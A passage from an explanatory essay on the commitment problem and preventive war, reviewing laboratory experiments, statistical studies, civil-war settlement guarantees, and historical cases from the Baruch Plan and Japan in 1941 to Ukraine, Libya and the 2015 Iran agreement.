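They may instead have built up reputations. A pair that had fought in one round was about 37 percentage points more likely to fight in the next. Players may have remembered and retaliated, or some pairs may have been more quarrelsome from the start.

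An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) found that a longer future led to more fighting. He had 72 students play a game based on Fearon's model of preventive war, in which two players divide $1 in each period. After each period, the game continues with probability δ, which has the same effect as a discount factor. The rising player's chance of winning a fight is 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in every later one. A fight costs each player 20 cents, and the winner keeps the whole dollar in every period until the game ends.

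Half of the students played with δ = 0.3. An immediate fight is then worth $0.80 to a declining player and peace can be worth up to $1.07, so theory predicts no wars. The others played with δ = 0.7, which makes a fight worth about $2.13 and peace at most $1.56. No first offer can then prevent a war, because the declining player would probably have to live with the new balance of power for some time.

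The students played everyone in their session once and then did so again. The first time, they rejected first-period offers about equally often with the longer future (54 per cent) and the shorter one (55 per cent). The second time, the rates were 63 and 51 per cent, a difference that is in the predicted direction but only suggestive (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). The difference is much clearer for offers of at least 70 cents, which players rejected 61 per cent of the time with the longer future and 35 per cent with the shorter one. Offers below 50 cents show no such difference because players almost always rejected them.

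As the players gained experience, their behaviour moved closer to the rates of 100 per cent and zero that the theory predicts, but remained far from them. Tingley also ran the longer game with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, but the margin of error ranged from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

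Dal Bó found that players were less opportunistic under a longer future, but they were playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody becomes stronger. Quek describes an experiment by McBride and Skaperdas that supports Tingley's result with a different game. In their game, the winner of an early conflict gained an advantage in later periods, and players fought more often when the game was more likely to continue.

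The results from Nanjing are consistent with this because repetition worked differently there. In Tingley's game, a higher chance of continuing means that the declining player stays weak for longer before the pair separates. In Abbink and colleagues' game, the declining player becomes strong again at the start of each round, so a rising player who is stingy in the second stage of one round can expect an attack in the first stage of the next.

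Abbink and colleagues suggest that repeated play may represent intensive exchange between two powers. That is reasonable for rivals who have many separate disputes and are each stronger in some of them, but repeated play offers little evidence about an advantage that arrives once and lasts. Tingley's game is closer to that situation.

### Would people use the advantage?

Almost all of the rising players in Quek's experiment took advantage of their new strength. People may be more restrained when they think about what their country should do. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley described a dispute between the United States and another country to survey respondents and asked what the United States should do and why. The descriptions varied in whether the United States was gaining or losing power, how large the shift was, and whether the two countries had publicly committed to the existing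 division of territory.

When the United States was declining, a larger shift in power made respondents more worried about the other country's credibility and more willing to use force. Some explained their choice with reasoning much like that in the bargaining models. Others mainly weighed costs and benefits or looked for alternatives to military force. When the United States was rising, some wanted to use its new power to get better terms, but most did not.

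The simplest explanation for the difference from Quek's results is that survey respondents give up nothing by showing restraint, while laboratory players do. Tingley also draws on psychological research suggesting that people dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, and that they rarely think of their own country's growing power as a threat to others. If governments share these attitudes, a declining country might attack a rival that would not have tried to change the old terms. But the declining country could not safely count on such restraint, because some respondents did want to exploit the advantage and it would not know which kind of government it faced.

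Prior public commitments reduced the effect of a large shift, even though nothing enforced them. Tingley attributes this to a widespread belief that countries should act consistently with what they have said. Players in Nanjing gave no weight to announced plans, but those plans came from an anonymous stranger whom they would usually not recognise in a later round. A government that breaks a public commitment has to answer to people who remember it. These survey answers are evidence of public opinion, which may influence leaders, so they are only indirect evidence of what leaders would do.

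### How far the results carry over

The stakes in these experiments were a few dollars, far smaller than the stakes of a war. In the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek argues that small stakes might make the commitment problem look weaker than it is, because people are probably less trusting when a broken promise could get people killed. But real wars are also far more expensive than laboratory ones, and the laboratory wars in Nanjing nearly disappeared when fighting was expensive. Raising all the stakes together could therefore make fighting either more or less common.

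Because the players were students, the exact rates are less reliable than the comparisons between versions. There is no obvious reason a political leader would respond to binding promises in the opposite way from a student. Tingley suggests that people with more experience of shifting power might behave as the theory predicts sooner, which fits how his students changed as they played. But leaders also have to deal with advisers, rivals and voters, which the players did not.

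A more serious limitation is that the instructions told players exactly when power would shift, by how much, and what their chances or payoffs would be in a fight. A real declining party has to guess all of this, and its rival may be hiding the information. The experiments therefore isolate the commitment problem well, but they can't show how often it would lead to war when one side only suspects that the other is about to become much stronger.

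The players also could not change or cap the shift, inspect each other, exchange hostages or bring in a guarantor. Abbink and colleagues propose letting the current bargain affect the chance of winning later, as in Fearon's model of concessions. They expect that generous concessions would then make an attack less likely and stingy ones would make it more likely.

Finally, no player could suffer a loss as final as elimination. A declining player in Nanjing who trusted the wrong person had a bad round, then received another 5 tokens and started again. Such a player can risk trusting a stranger's promise and learn from the result. A country facing a rival on the verge of a decisive advantage may not get a second chance if it trusts that rival and is betrayed. It might be much less trusting than the students were, but it might also be more reluctant to start a war it could lose.

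## What statistics on wars and settlements show

Researchers who study real wars, unlike those who run experiments, have to infer how each side expected power to shift, but most of their data record how strong each country actually became. Expectations and outcomes can differ greatly because a successful preventive war stops the shift in power that prompted it.

Suppose a researcher has data on 100 pairs of countries. In 20 of them, both sides expect one to gain a powerful navy, and ten of those pairs fight. In the other 80, nobody expects a shift in power, and four pairs fight over something else. Expecting a shift therefore raises the risk of war from 5 to 50 per cent. But suppose all ten preventive wars succeed in stopping the navy from being built. Power then shifts in only ten pairs, and none of them fought. It doesn't shift in the other 90, and 14 of those fought, so it will look to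 the researcher as if shifts in power prevent wars.

Agreements also distort the data. If party 1 accepts a cap on its fleet, the data show a small shift in power followed by peace, and the peace is not attributed to the cap. If party 1 never builds a fleet because it fears an attack, there is no shift to record.

An online teaching text, *Commitment Problems*, uses a simpler method, comparing later shifts in the balance of power across all pairs of states with the chance of a militarised dispute. This may work reasonably well for minor clashes that don't affect either side's growth, but it works much less well for wars that one side starts in order to stop the other's growth.

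### Forecasts of future power

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, try to measure expectations about future power. They use a statistical model to forecast each state's power, and from that they estimate its future probability of winning a war, which is close to what p stands for in the formal models. They find that when a state's estimated future probability of winning rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it.

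This supports the theory's central prediction more directly than a comparison with the shifts in power that actually happened could. But the forecasts come from a model, and leaders may have known things it leaves out, such as a secret weapons programme, or missed trends it includes. If these differences are random, they probably make the relationship look weaker than it is. A more serious problem is that some states may arm because they already expect a war, in which case their forecast power would rise before an attack without being the reason for it.

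The result also concerns a general tendency, so it does not test Powell's threshold. Testing it would require knowing how much of the benefits each war was going to destroy and how patient the leaders were. Monteiro and Debs also note that large and rapid shifts in economic power are exceedingly rare, so there are few to learn from. Evidence that a slightly faster rise makes war slightly more likely may be a poor guide to what happens when one side is about to overtake the other completely.

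Two possible rises in a party's chance of winning can also carry different risks even if their average size is the same. The theoretical part of *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) concludes that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. The fishing example shows one way this can happen. With δ = 0.99, attacking today is worth 56 to party 2. Suppose party 1's chance of winning may rise permanently, either by 0.1 with an even chance of arriving each season, or by 0.5 with a one in ten chance. Either adds 0.05 on average next season. Party 2 can get up to about 69 by staying at peace if it faces the smaller rise, but only about 42 if it faces the larger one, in which case it does better to attack. Although the larger rise is unlikely to come next season, it will almost certainly come eventually.

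The same article extends an earlier study by Lemke of pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, and presents evidence that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely, even though expensive credit also makes a war harder to pay for. The shortage of ready money that Powell describes may explain this, because a government that cannot borrow cheaply will find it harder to pay a rival not to attack. But lenders may also charge more when they see a war coming, so the risk of war could be raising interest rates instead.

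### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) is much better known than any of these studies. It lists 16 cases over about five centuries in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Even if these were a random sample, 12 wars in 16 cases would be consistent with a true rate of war from about 48 to 93 per cent.

Allison's cases are not a random sample, and critics have objected to how he chose and coded them. Rivalries that ended in a great war are hard to overlook, but the list may miss peaceful rises that the ruling power accommodated so early that they never looked like challenges. Adding 12 such cases would lower the share that ended in war from 75 to 43 per cent. The count also has no comparison group. Great powers fought often in earlier centuries, and the count doesn't show how often they went to war when neither was overtaking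 the other.

How cases are coded matters because the theory depends on who is rising relative to whom. Allison treats Germany before 1914 as a rising power facing Britain. On another common reading, German leaders worried more about Russia's growth, which would make Germany the declining party. The war fits the theory quite well on that reading, but not as an example of a rising power challenging a ruling one. Only wars that ruling powers started in order to stop a rival's rise are preventive attacks, and Allison's total of 12 also includes wars that began in other ways.

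### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are better cases for studying large shifts in power, because other governments can often see the shift coming years ahead. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a state's rivals therefore have both time and reason to settle their grievances by force before the bomb is ready. Their cross-national analyses of weapons programmes and the onset of militarised conflict support this argument.

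Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, study attacks on nuclear programmes themselves. Their dataset covers 1941 to 2000 and includes every case they could find in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, for example by authorising an attack that never took place or asking another country to help. Including attacks that were only considered reduces the measurement problem, because researchers can see that a government was alarmed even if it did not attack.

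In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which includes cases after 2000, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials. These belonged to the programmes of four countries without the bomb: Germany (through a plant in occupied Norway), Iraq, Iran and Syria. He also describes how governments seriously considered attacking at least six other countries and then dropped the plans. For example, Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility in 1967, and Pakistan considered attacking Indian installations in 1984. The table gives four cases in which he comments on why no attack took place.

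| Who considered attacking | Target | Period | Why no attack took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | Officials thought the military costs too high |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | It asked the United States for help and got no positive response |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | Leaders feared international condemnation; they approved one raid and then called it off |
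| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Officials feared the military costs, and the two sides reached a deal |

Open attacks in peacetime are rarer still. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, January 2012) counted only two since 1941, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Most of the other attacks came during wars already under way. These are weaker evidence of preventive motives, because a country already at war risks much less by bombing one more target. Iraq's raids on Iran's Bushehr power plant in the 1980s, for instance, were part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial sites.

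Fuhrmann and Kreps' statistical analysis found that three factors made a state more likely to attack another or seriously consider it: earlier violent conflict between the two, a highly autocratic government in the target, and divergent foreign policy interests. The estimated coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Fox and colleagues got the same coefficient when they reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code. That rules out a calculation error, but they did not check whether the result holds under other reasonable methods.

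These findings don't fit very well with Fearon's account of preventive attacks, in which the declining party need not think that its rival is aggressive. Governments seem to care a great deal about who is getting the bomb. Fuhrmann finds it unthinkable that the United States would have attacked British nuclear plants in the early 1950s. This may be partly because a bomb changes the terms of a bargain only if two states have something to bargain over, and a history of war is a sign that they do. But the effect of autocracy suggests that fear of how a government will behave also matters, separately from how strong it will be.

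The evidence on whether the likely consequences of an attack deter states is harder to reconcile. In the statistical analysis, neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred states from attacking. But American officials decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and Indian officials worried about condemnation. Such consequences may matter most when a government has drawn up plans to attack and has to decide whether to carry them out. There are too few of these decisions to learn much about them from statistics. Outsiders also have difficulty measuring how severe leaders expected retaliation to be.

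Large expected shifts in power seem to lead to attacks much less often than models with short time horizons and easy victories imply. Bélanger (2018) finds it puzzling that the United States has so seldom responded to proliferation with preventive attacks, given how much nuclear weapons can shift power. One reason may be that bombing a programme often does not stop it. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked them, while Iran had several. Fuhrmann thinks past strikes did delay weapons programmes, but Horschig (2024), in *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that the 1981 raid, which was meant to prevent a shift in power, triggered a weapons programme in Iraq where there had not been one before.

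Another reason may be that a first bomb does not give its owner a decisive advantage. Fuhrmann cites research on more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which states demanded a change to the status quo. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded. Governments' past restraint towards nuclear programmes may therefore not carry over to a capability that would let its owner dictate terms.

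The totals also depend on what counts as an attack. Horschig counts 70 since 1942 because she includes assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks. Seven came in roughly the two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, more than in any earlier two-year period. Her list shows that governments often choose cheaper and more deniable means than an air raid. The formal models mostly leave these means out. But her list also includes computer intrusions at American national laboratories in 2022, which are hard to see as attempts to stop a rival from getting its first bomb. Covert attacks are also more likely to come to light now than in the 1950s, so some of the increase may be in reporting.

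In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, mainly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Israel attacked in June 2025. According to The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?*, the Israeli military described the operation as a pre-emptive offensive against Iran's nuclear programme. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so the attack is consistent with the finding about earlier violence. It also shows that a low estimated risk in one year is weak evidence about the risk over the next thirteen.

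### Guarantees in civil wars

Civil wars provide better evidence on outside enforcement, because peace itself creates the dangerous shift in power. Unlike two countries that make peace, the two sides in a civil war usually have to disband or merge their armies, and while they do so, a side that cheats may be able to destroy the other. Walter (1997) argues in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that this is why 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended at the negotiating table, compared with only 20 per cent of civil wars.

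She studied 41 civil wars from that period, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. In 17 of them, the two sides held serious talks, and in nearly all of those they at least drafted a ceasefire. But only eight wars ended in a settlement that lasted five years, which was her test of success. Agreements in China, Greece, Vietnam, Laos, Jordan, Uganda and Chad all broke down within a year.

Walter counted an agreement as having an outside guarantee if another power promised to protect the two sides while they carried it out. The promise could take the form of a public statement, a force of at least 500 soldiers, or an army of 10,000 or more.

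| Wars with serious talks | Number | Settlements that lasted five years |
|---|---|---|
| With an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Without one | 11 | 2 |

Walter compares all 41 wars, but 24 of them had no serious talks and so no agreement to guarantee. The 17 in the table give a fairer test. If guarantees made no difference, a split this favourable to them would occur by chance only about once in 440 times. The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, also fit the argument. Neither side in these wars had a well-organised army of its own, so there was no dangerous period of disarmament.

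Walter says in a footnote that she counted massive foreign armies as guarantees if they brought peace, so the success of guaranteed settlements is partly true by definition. This affects two cases, the American intervention in Lebanon in 1958 and the Syrian one in 1976. The 1976 case is doubtful anyway, since historians usually date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990. If both cases are dropped, four out of four settlements with guarantees succeeded, compared with two out of eleven without guarantees. A gap that large would still happen by chance only about once in 90 times.

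Vietnam and Laos raise a similar problem. Foreign troops were present in both but left after the agreements, and fighting soon resumed. Walter does not count these troops as guarantors because they never intended to stay. That seems reasonable, but it is hard to judge an outsider's intentions independently when one already knows how the war ended.

Outside powers also choose which agreements to guarantee. If they prefer those that look likely to last anyway, the comparison exaggerates the effect of a guarantee. Dwyer noted in *Window for Peace* (2017) that nobody had yet systematically studied how guarantees come about. Walter's case histories provide some evidence that guarantees themselves matter. The Zimbabwean rebels signed the 1979 agreement only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops. Their leader, Robert Mugabe, later called the troops' presence at the rebels' assembly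 points "really vital". In Nigeria, the government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas, but no outsider guaranteed the offer and the talks failed.

In Walter's data, longer wars, stalemates and wars that killed a larger share of the population were all somewhat more likely to end in a settlement, as the bargaining models predict. The correlations were between 0.33 and 0.38, compared with 0.84 for guarantees. Only five of the 14 longest wars ended in a lasting settlement. However, the models concern the losses that the parties expect from further fighting, and these measures cover only past losses.

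Walter's results for separatist wars fit the theory poorly. If a country splits in two, both sides can keep their armies, so the commitment problem should be milder. Yet only one of seven separatist wars ended in a settlement, and that one, in Sudan, kept the country together. Walter suggests that governments may care about their reputation with other groups that might want to leave. If so, a government may refuse a workable deal to avoid encouraging those groups.

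The guarantors in her cases were generally stronger than the parties they restrained. Syria could occupy Lebanon, and Britain was much stronger than Zimbabwe. So none of these cases can show whether a guarantee would hold against a party about to become stronger than every possible guarantor.

### Sharing power after a war

The weakest guarantee in Walter's data was Emperor Haile Selassie's promise in 1972 that Ethiopia would protect the Sudanese rebels. But the agreement gave southern Sudan its own government and tax revenue, and divided the southern command of the army equally between northerners and southerners. The Lebanese agreements settled much less about who would hold power, and both came with large foreign armies. Walter concludes that the more strength each side keeps under the agreement, the less outside protection it needs. With only six cases, the pattern is plausible but not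 established.

Her later book, *Committing to Peace*, extends the data to 1992 and again finds that the parties rarely settle without active outside help. It gives more weight to power-sharing, treating guaranteed places in the first postwar government as a requirement alongside protection during disarmament.

Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie looked at whether parties carried out the power-sharing they had agreed to. According to a literature review, *Mediated War and Civil War*, they distinguish political, territorial, military and economic power-sharing, and find that implementing these arrangements may make peace last longer. However, former enemies are most likely to implement an agreement when they already trust each other or have little to gain from another war, so implementation may be a sign that peace was going to last, as well as a cause of it. *Mediated War and Civil War* also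 reports Fortna's finding that peace tends to last longer where there are peacekeepers.

The kind of power the parties share probably matters too. In 1977 Mugabe said he would rather control the army and let Ian Smith, the leader of the white government, have every seat in parliament than win a majority while Smith kept the army.

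## What historical cases show

Minutes, cables and memoirs sometimes show which offers governments turned down and why, information that statistics on past wars cannot provide. The case closest to a decisive advantage is 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. American leaders might have used that lead to make a lasting deal with the Soviet Union, or to attack it before it caught up, but they did neither.

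### A monopoly that could not last

American officials knew that other countries would eventually build the bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a plan for international control published in March 1946, was written by a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The report predicted that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. Although the United States was far ahead, in terms of the bargaining models it was the declining party and the Soviet Union was the rising one.

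*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspectors alone could not police atomic energy, because a country needs most of the same plants for power stations as for bombs. It proposed that an international authority own every dangerous plant and spread the plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its own soil, the seizure would alert other countries, which would still have plants with which to respond. The report called for danger signals that would come early enough for other countries to act, which in effect meant lengthening the breakout time.

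The authority would also need American knowledge. The consultants could not say how much the theoretical part would help a rival, but they thought it might shorten an effort of many years by a year or so, or by no significant amount. It was harder to decide when to hand over the plants and the bombs.

### Who would disarm first

The consultants wanted to leave the timetable to the negotiators, but Acheson's committee made them add a section on stages (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). Vannevar Bush, a committee member, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the United States gave up its nuclear monopoly in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger side. Acheson wanted every country to keep to the first stage before anyone moved to the next. General Groves, who had run the wartime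 bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out so that Americans could see where they would stand if someone double-crossed them.

The consultants worried that this would write distrust of other countries into the plan, but they agreed. They pointed out in a new section that the plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would be in a "favorable position" if the plan broke down. They wrote this to reassure Americans, but Soviet leaders could also read it and find a description of what they had to fear.

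President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. Baruch's main change was to add penalties. The original plan had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust, according to OSTI's *international control*, on the US Department of Energy's history site. Baruch wanted punishment to be certain, with no member of the Security Council able to veto it. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival proposal.

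| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority takes control of raw materials | All countries agree to ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Destroyed once the authority is in place, with no fixed date | Destroyed within three months of the agreement |
| Checking | The authority owns the dangerous plants and inspects the rest | Countries work out the details after the ban |
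| Punishment | No country can veto it | Countries pass their own laws, and the veto stays |
| Who takes the larger risk first | Soviet Union | United States |

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines to foreigners and stopped work on its own bomb while the United States still had bombs. The United States could then have halted the process at any stage. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have scrapped its bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were still building one.

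The two sides would have found it hard to move at the same time. Gromyko thought three months was enough to destroy the bombs, but a working control system would have taken years to set up. The United States could have scrapped a few bombs each time inspectors gained access to another part of the Soviet Union. But even after the last bomb was scrapped, American engineers would have known how to make more, and they could have done so faster than Soviet engineers until an international authority took over the American plants.

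The veto mattered to Soviet leaders because they could see that they would be outvoted. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In 1948 the General Assembly approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have had to trust America's friends to judge it fairly. Baruch's rule would also have been much less useful against the United States, because no vote could have given other countries the means to punish the only country with atomic bombs.

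The talks dragged on until November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test.

### Whether Stalin would have accepted any deal

A simpler explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The historical note to the Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says that his close attention to the talks does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. He also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its nuclear monopoly.

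The Soviet position on inspection did change. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, complained that the Soviet delegation appeared to oppose verification itself. In November Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But Soviet negotiators then accepted only periodic inspections of declared plants and refused to let inspectors live in the country. According to the commission, they offered almost nothing for finding hidden plants. The concession was probably at least partly for show.

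Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up American weapons. Together, these remarks leave Stalin's motive unclear. He may have wanted a bomb for its own sake, in which case no deal was possible, or because he did not believe the Americans would ever disarm, which would be a commitment problem. Starting a programme within weeks of Hiroshima is consistent with either motive. The United States never offered to destroy its bombs early, though such an offer would have helped to distinguish the two. Wu also faults American policymakers for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

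### Why the United States did not attack

Some Americans reasoned like the declining party in the models. Groves wrote early in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country it did not fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them. Truman's government never adopted the idea.

One reason is that the monopoly was not a decisive advantage. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, concluded that an atomic attack alone would not force Soviet leaders to surrender, and that they could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. The monopoly also did not let the United States dictate terms in peacetime. While it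 lasted, communist governments took control of much of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin.

The fishing example shows why it matters so much here how destructive a war would be. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.5. With δ = 0.9, it attacks if a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, because the two sides' claims then add up to 10.8 and there is only 10 to share. If a war would destroy half, the claims add up to 6.75 and peace is possible. Peace becomes possible when a war would destroy about 26 per cent of the benefits. Nobody can measure these values for 1948, but a war across Europe so soon after the last one would surely have been very destructive.

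American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Waiting until the last moment to use an advantage works only if a party knows when the advantage will end, and the American nuclear monopoly ended before anyone had to decide whether to exploit it.

Finally, many Americans thought a preventive war would be wrong. NSC-68 gave this as a reason against one, and Truman publicly rejected the idea in September 1950. The models leave out such moral objections. It is hard to say how much these objections mattered, because there were also military reasons not to attack. A weapon that could disarm a rival quickly and with few losses would have been a much harder test of American restraint.

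### Japan in 1941

Japan attacked as its strength was declining. Copeland argues that it attacked because its leaders expected to lose trade. Quek studies how the leaders argued among themselves, using records of conferences between ministers and military chiefs from July to December 1941. He compares what they said before and after the American oil embargo took effect on 1 August.

At the imperial conference in July, Japan's leaders accepted that they might end up at war with the United States, but nobody proposed a specific plan to attack it, and several speakers wanted to avoid a clash. By the September conference the argument had changed, and the prime minister and the next two speakers all opened with Japan's declining strength. The head of the planning board warned that liquid fuel would run out by June or July of 1942 even with strict rationing. A briefing paper predicted that the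 American navy would overtake Japan's after the autumn of 1942. In November, Tojo, by then prime minister, feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

The leaders did not want to make concessions for a temporary peace because, according to the same briefing paper, a stronger United States would then demand more and more until Japan lay at its feet. This is almost exactly Fearon's account of why a declining party attacks.

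A limited deal may have been possible at first. The historian Akira Iriye suggests in the interview *American reaction* that in August Japan could probably have bought oil again if it had left southern Indochina, or perhaps all of Indochina. In November Japan offered to withdraw from the south in return for oil and an end to American interference in its war in China. The United States replied by demanding that Japan leave both Indochina and China.

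The Americans had good reason to doubt Japanese promises. At the July conference, a senior adviser, Hara Yoshimichi, said that nobody would think it treachery if Japan broke its three-month-old neutrality pact with the Soviet Union. American officials could suspect that Japan was willing to break agreements without having heard his remark.

The leaders also set a deadline for diplomacy because they thought every month of delay weakened them, and in November their foreign minister complained that the deadline left little room for a settlement. Quek suspects that such haste adds to the risk of war, although a small experiment on this gave inconsistent results.

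The historian Eri Hotta gives a different account in *Japan 1941* (2013), a public conversation at the Carnegie Council. The army and navy were competing for money, and both were split into factions. Senior officers acted boldly to save face and to appease aggressive younger officers. Civilian ministers went along because they gradually convinced themselves that a diplomatic breakthrough would cancel the plans they were approving. The emperor later said he had feared a coup if he refused. In Hotta's view, the attack on Pearl Harbor was a gamble. Japanese leaders hoped that heavy damage to the American fleet would make the United States negotiate, and they had no plan for ending the war if it did not. In *A High-Stakes Gamble*, a review of Hotta's book, Kingston adds that because of how decisions were made, nobody felt responsible for starting the war.

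Her account raises a problem for Quek's evidence. If leaders were putting on a front in these meetings, the records show which arguments were respectable, but not necessarily which ones persuaded anyone. Quek assumes that any influential reason for war would have left a trace in the records. He also notes that an army officer kept them, which may have biased them towards military concerns.

Service rivalry and fear of the younger officers were as strong in July as in September, so they don't explain why the case for attacking the United States appeared only after the embargo. The two accounts fit together fairly well if the embargo gave Japan the reason to act soon and the politics explain why so few people questioned the odds of winning.

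An attack can be rational even if it will probably fail. Suppose a declining party has a 0.3 chance of winning now and none from next season on. With the usual numbers, attacking is worth 2.4 to it. If its rival will dictate terms later, peace is worth only 1, even if the declining party gets this season's entire catch, so it should attack. But if the rival could promise to take no more than it would get by fighting, peace would be worth 2.8. Japan's leaders may therefore have been right to fear decline but wrong about how harsh the eventual American terms would be. Hotta's description of their self-deception gives some reason to think they exaggerated that harshness.

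### Ukraine's assurances

In Japan's case the shift in power came from outside the deal, but when a country gives up weapons in return for a promise, the deal itself causes the shift.

After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, though Ukrainian engineers might in time have found a way around them. Many Ukrainian politicians saw the danger of giving the warheads up. When the parliament approved a nuclear arms treaty in November 1993, it attached 13 conditions, including a demand for security guarantees.

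In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use force against it except in self-defence, and not to put economic pressure on it to gain advantages. They also promised to seek action from the UN Security Council if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. None of them promised to fight for Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a military commitment, although the Ukrainian and Russian texts use the word for "guarantees".

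Ukraine also received fuel for its power stations and American money for dismantling the weapons. It received these as it gave up the warheads, and this part of the deal worked. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

The promise about borders lasted until 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. President Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had no agreement. Russia's foreign minister did not attend the consultations Ukraine requested, and Russia could veto any Security Council action. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions and, after the full-scale invasion of 2022, sent large quantities of weapons. They arguably kept their own promises, which were limited.

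Russia probably broke the deal as much because its aims had changed as because Ukraine could no longer punish it. It waited nearly two decades after the warheads had gone, and it acted when Ukraine was moving closer to the European Union. If Ukraine had tried to keep the warheads, it might have deterred Russia, or it might have faced sanctions and a preventive attack in the 1990s, when its economy was collapsing. The case shows that the assurance was weak, but we can't conclude from it that Ukraine had a better choice.

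### Libya's bargain

Libya gave up much less. In December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed with the United States and Britain to end his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but was still far from having a bomb. Within weeks American planes were carrying away the most sensitive equipment.

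In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. By most accounts, American and British negotiators also let Gaddafi understand that they wanted to change his policies, not his government. The United States signed no treaty binding later presidents to this.

In 2011 Gaddafi used his army against an uprising. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO's air campaign helped the rebels overthrow him. The rebels killed him that October. In March, North Korea's government had already described the 2003 bargain as a trick to disarm Libya before invading it.

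After Gaddafi agreed to disarm in 2003, the United States and Britain improved relations with him for seven years. They turned against him because of a revolt that nobody had predicted at the time of the deal, so the record does not suggest that they had planned to cheat him. The deal still had a commitment problem, because Gaddafi needed a promise that would hold even when Western governments had a new reason to break it, and by then he had little left to punish them with. Keeping his weapons programme might not have saved him either, since it was so far from success. The case may matter most for what other governments learned from it, which probably made later disarmament deals harder.

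### Iran from the 2015 agreement to the withdrawal

Iran's rivals feared that it could soon build a nuclear bomb. In July 2015 it reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that addressed this fear with physical limits. Iran cut its stock of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and made its unfinished reactor at Arak unusable for producing bomb material. American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors could watch every stage from the uranium mines onwards.

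The negotiators also kept the veto, which had divided Baruch and Gromyko, from blocking sanctions. If any of the other parties complained of a serious breach by Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would restore them.

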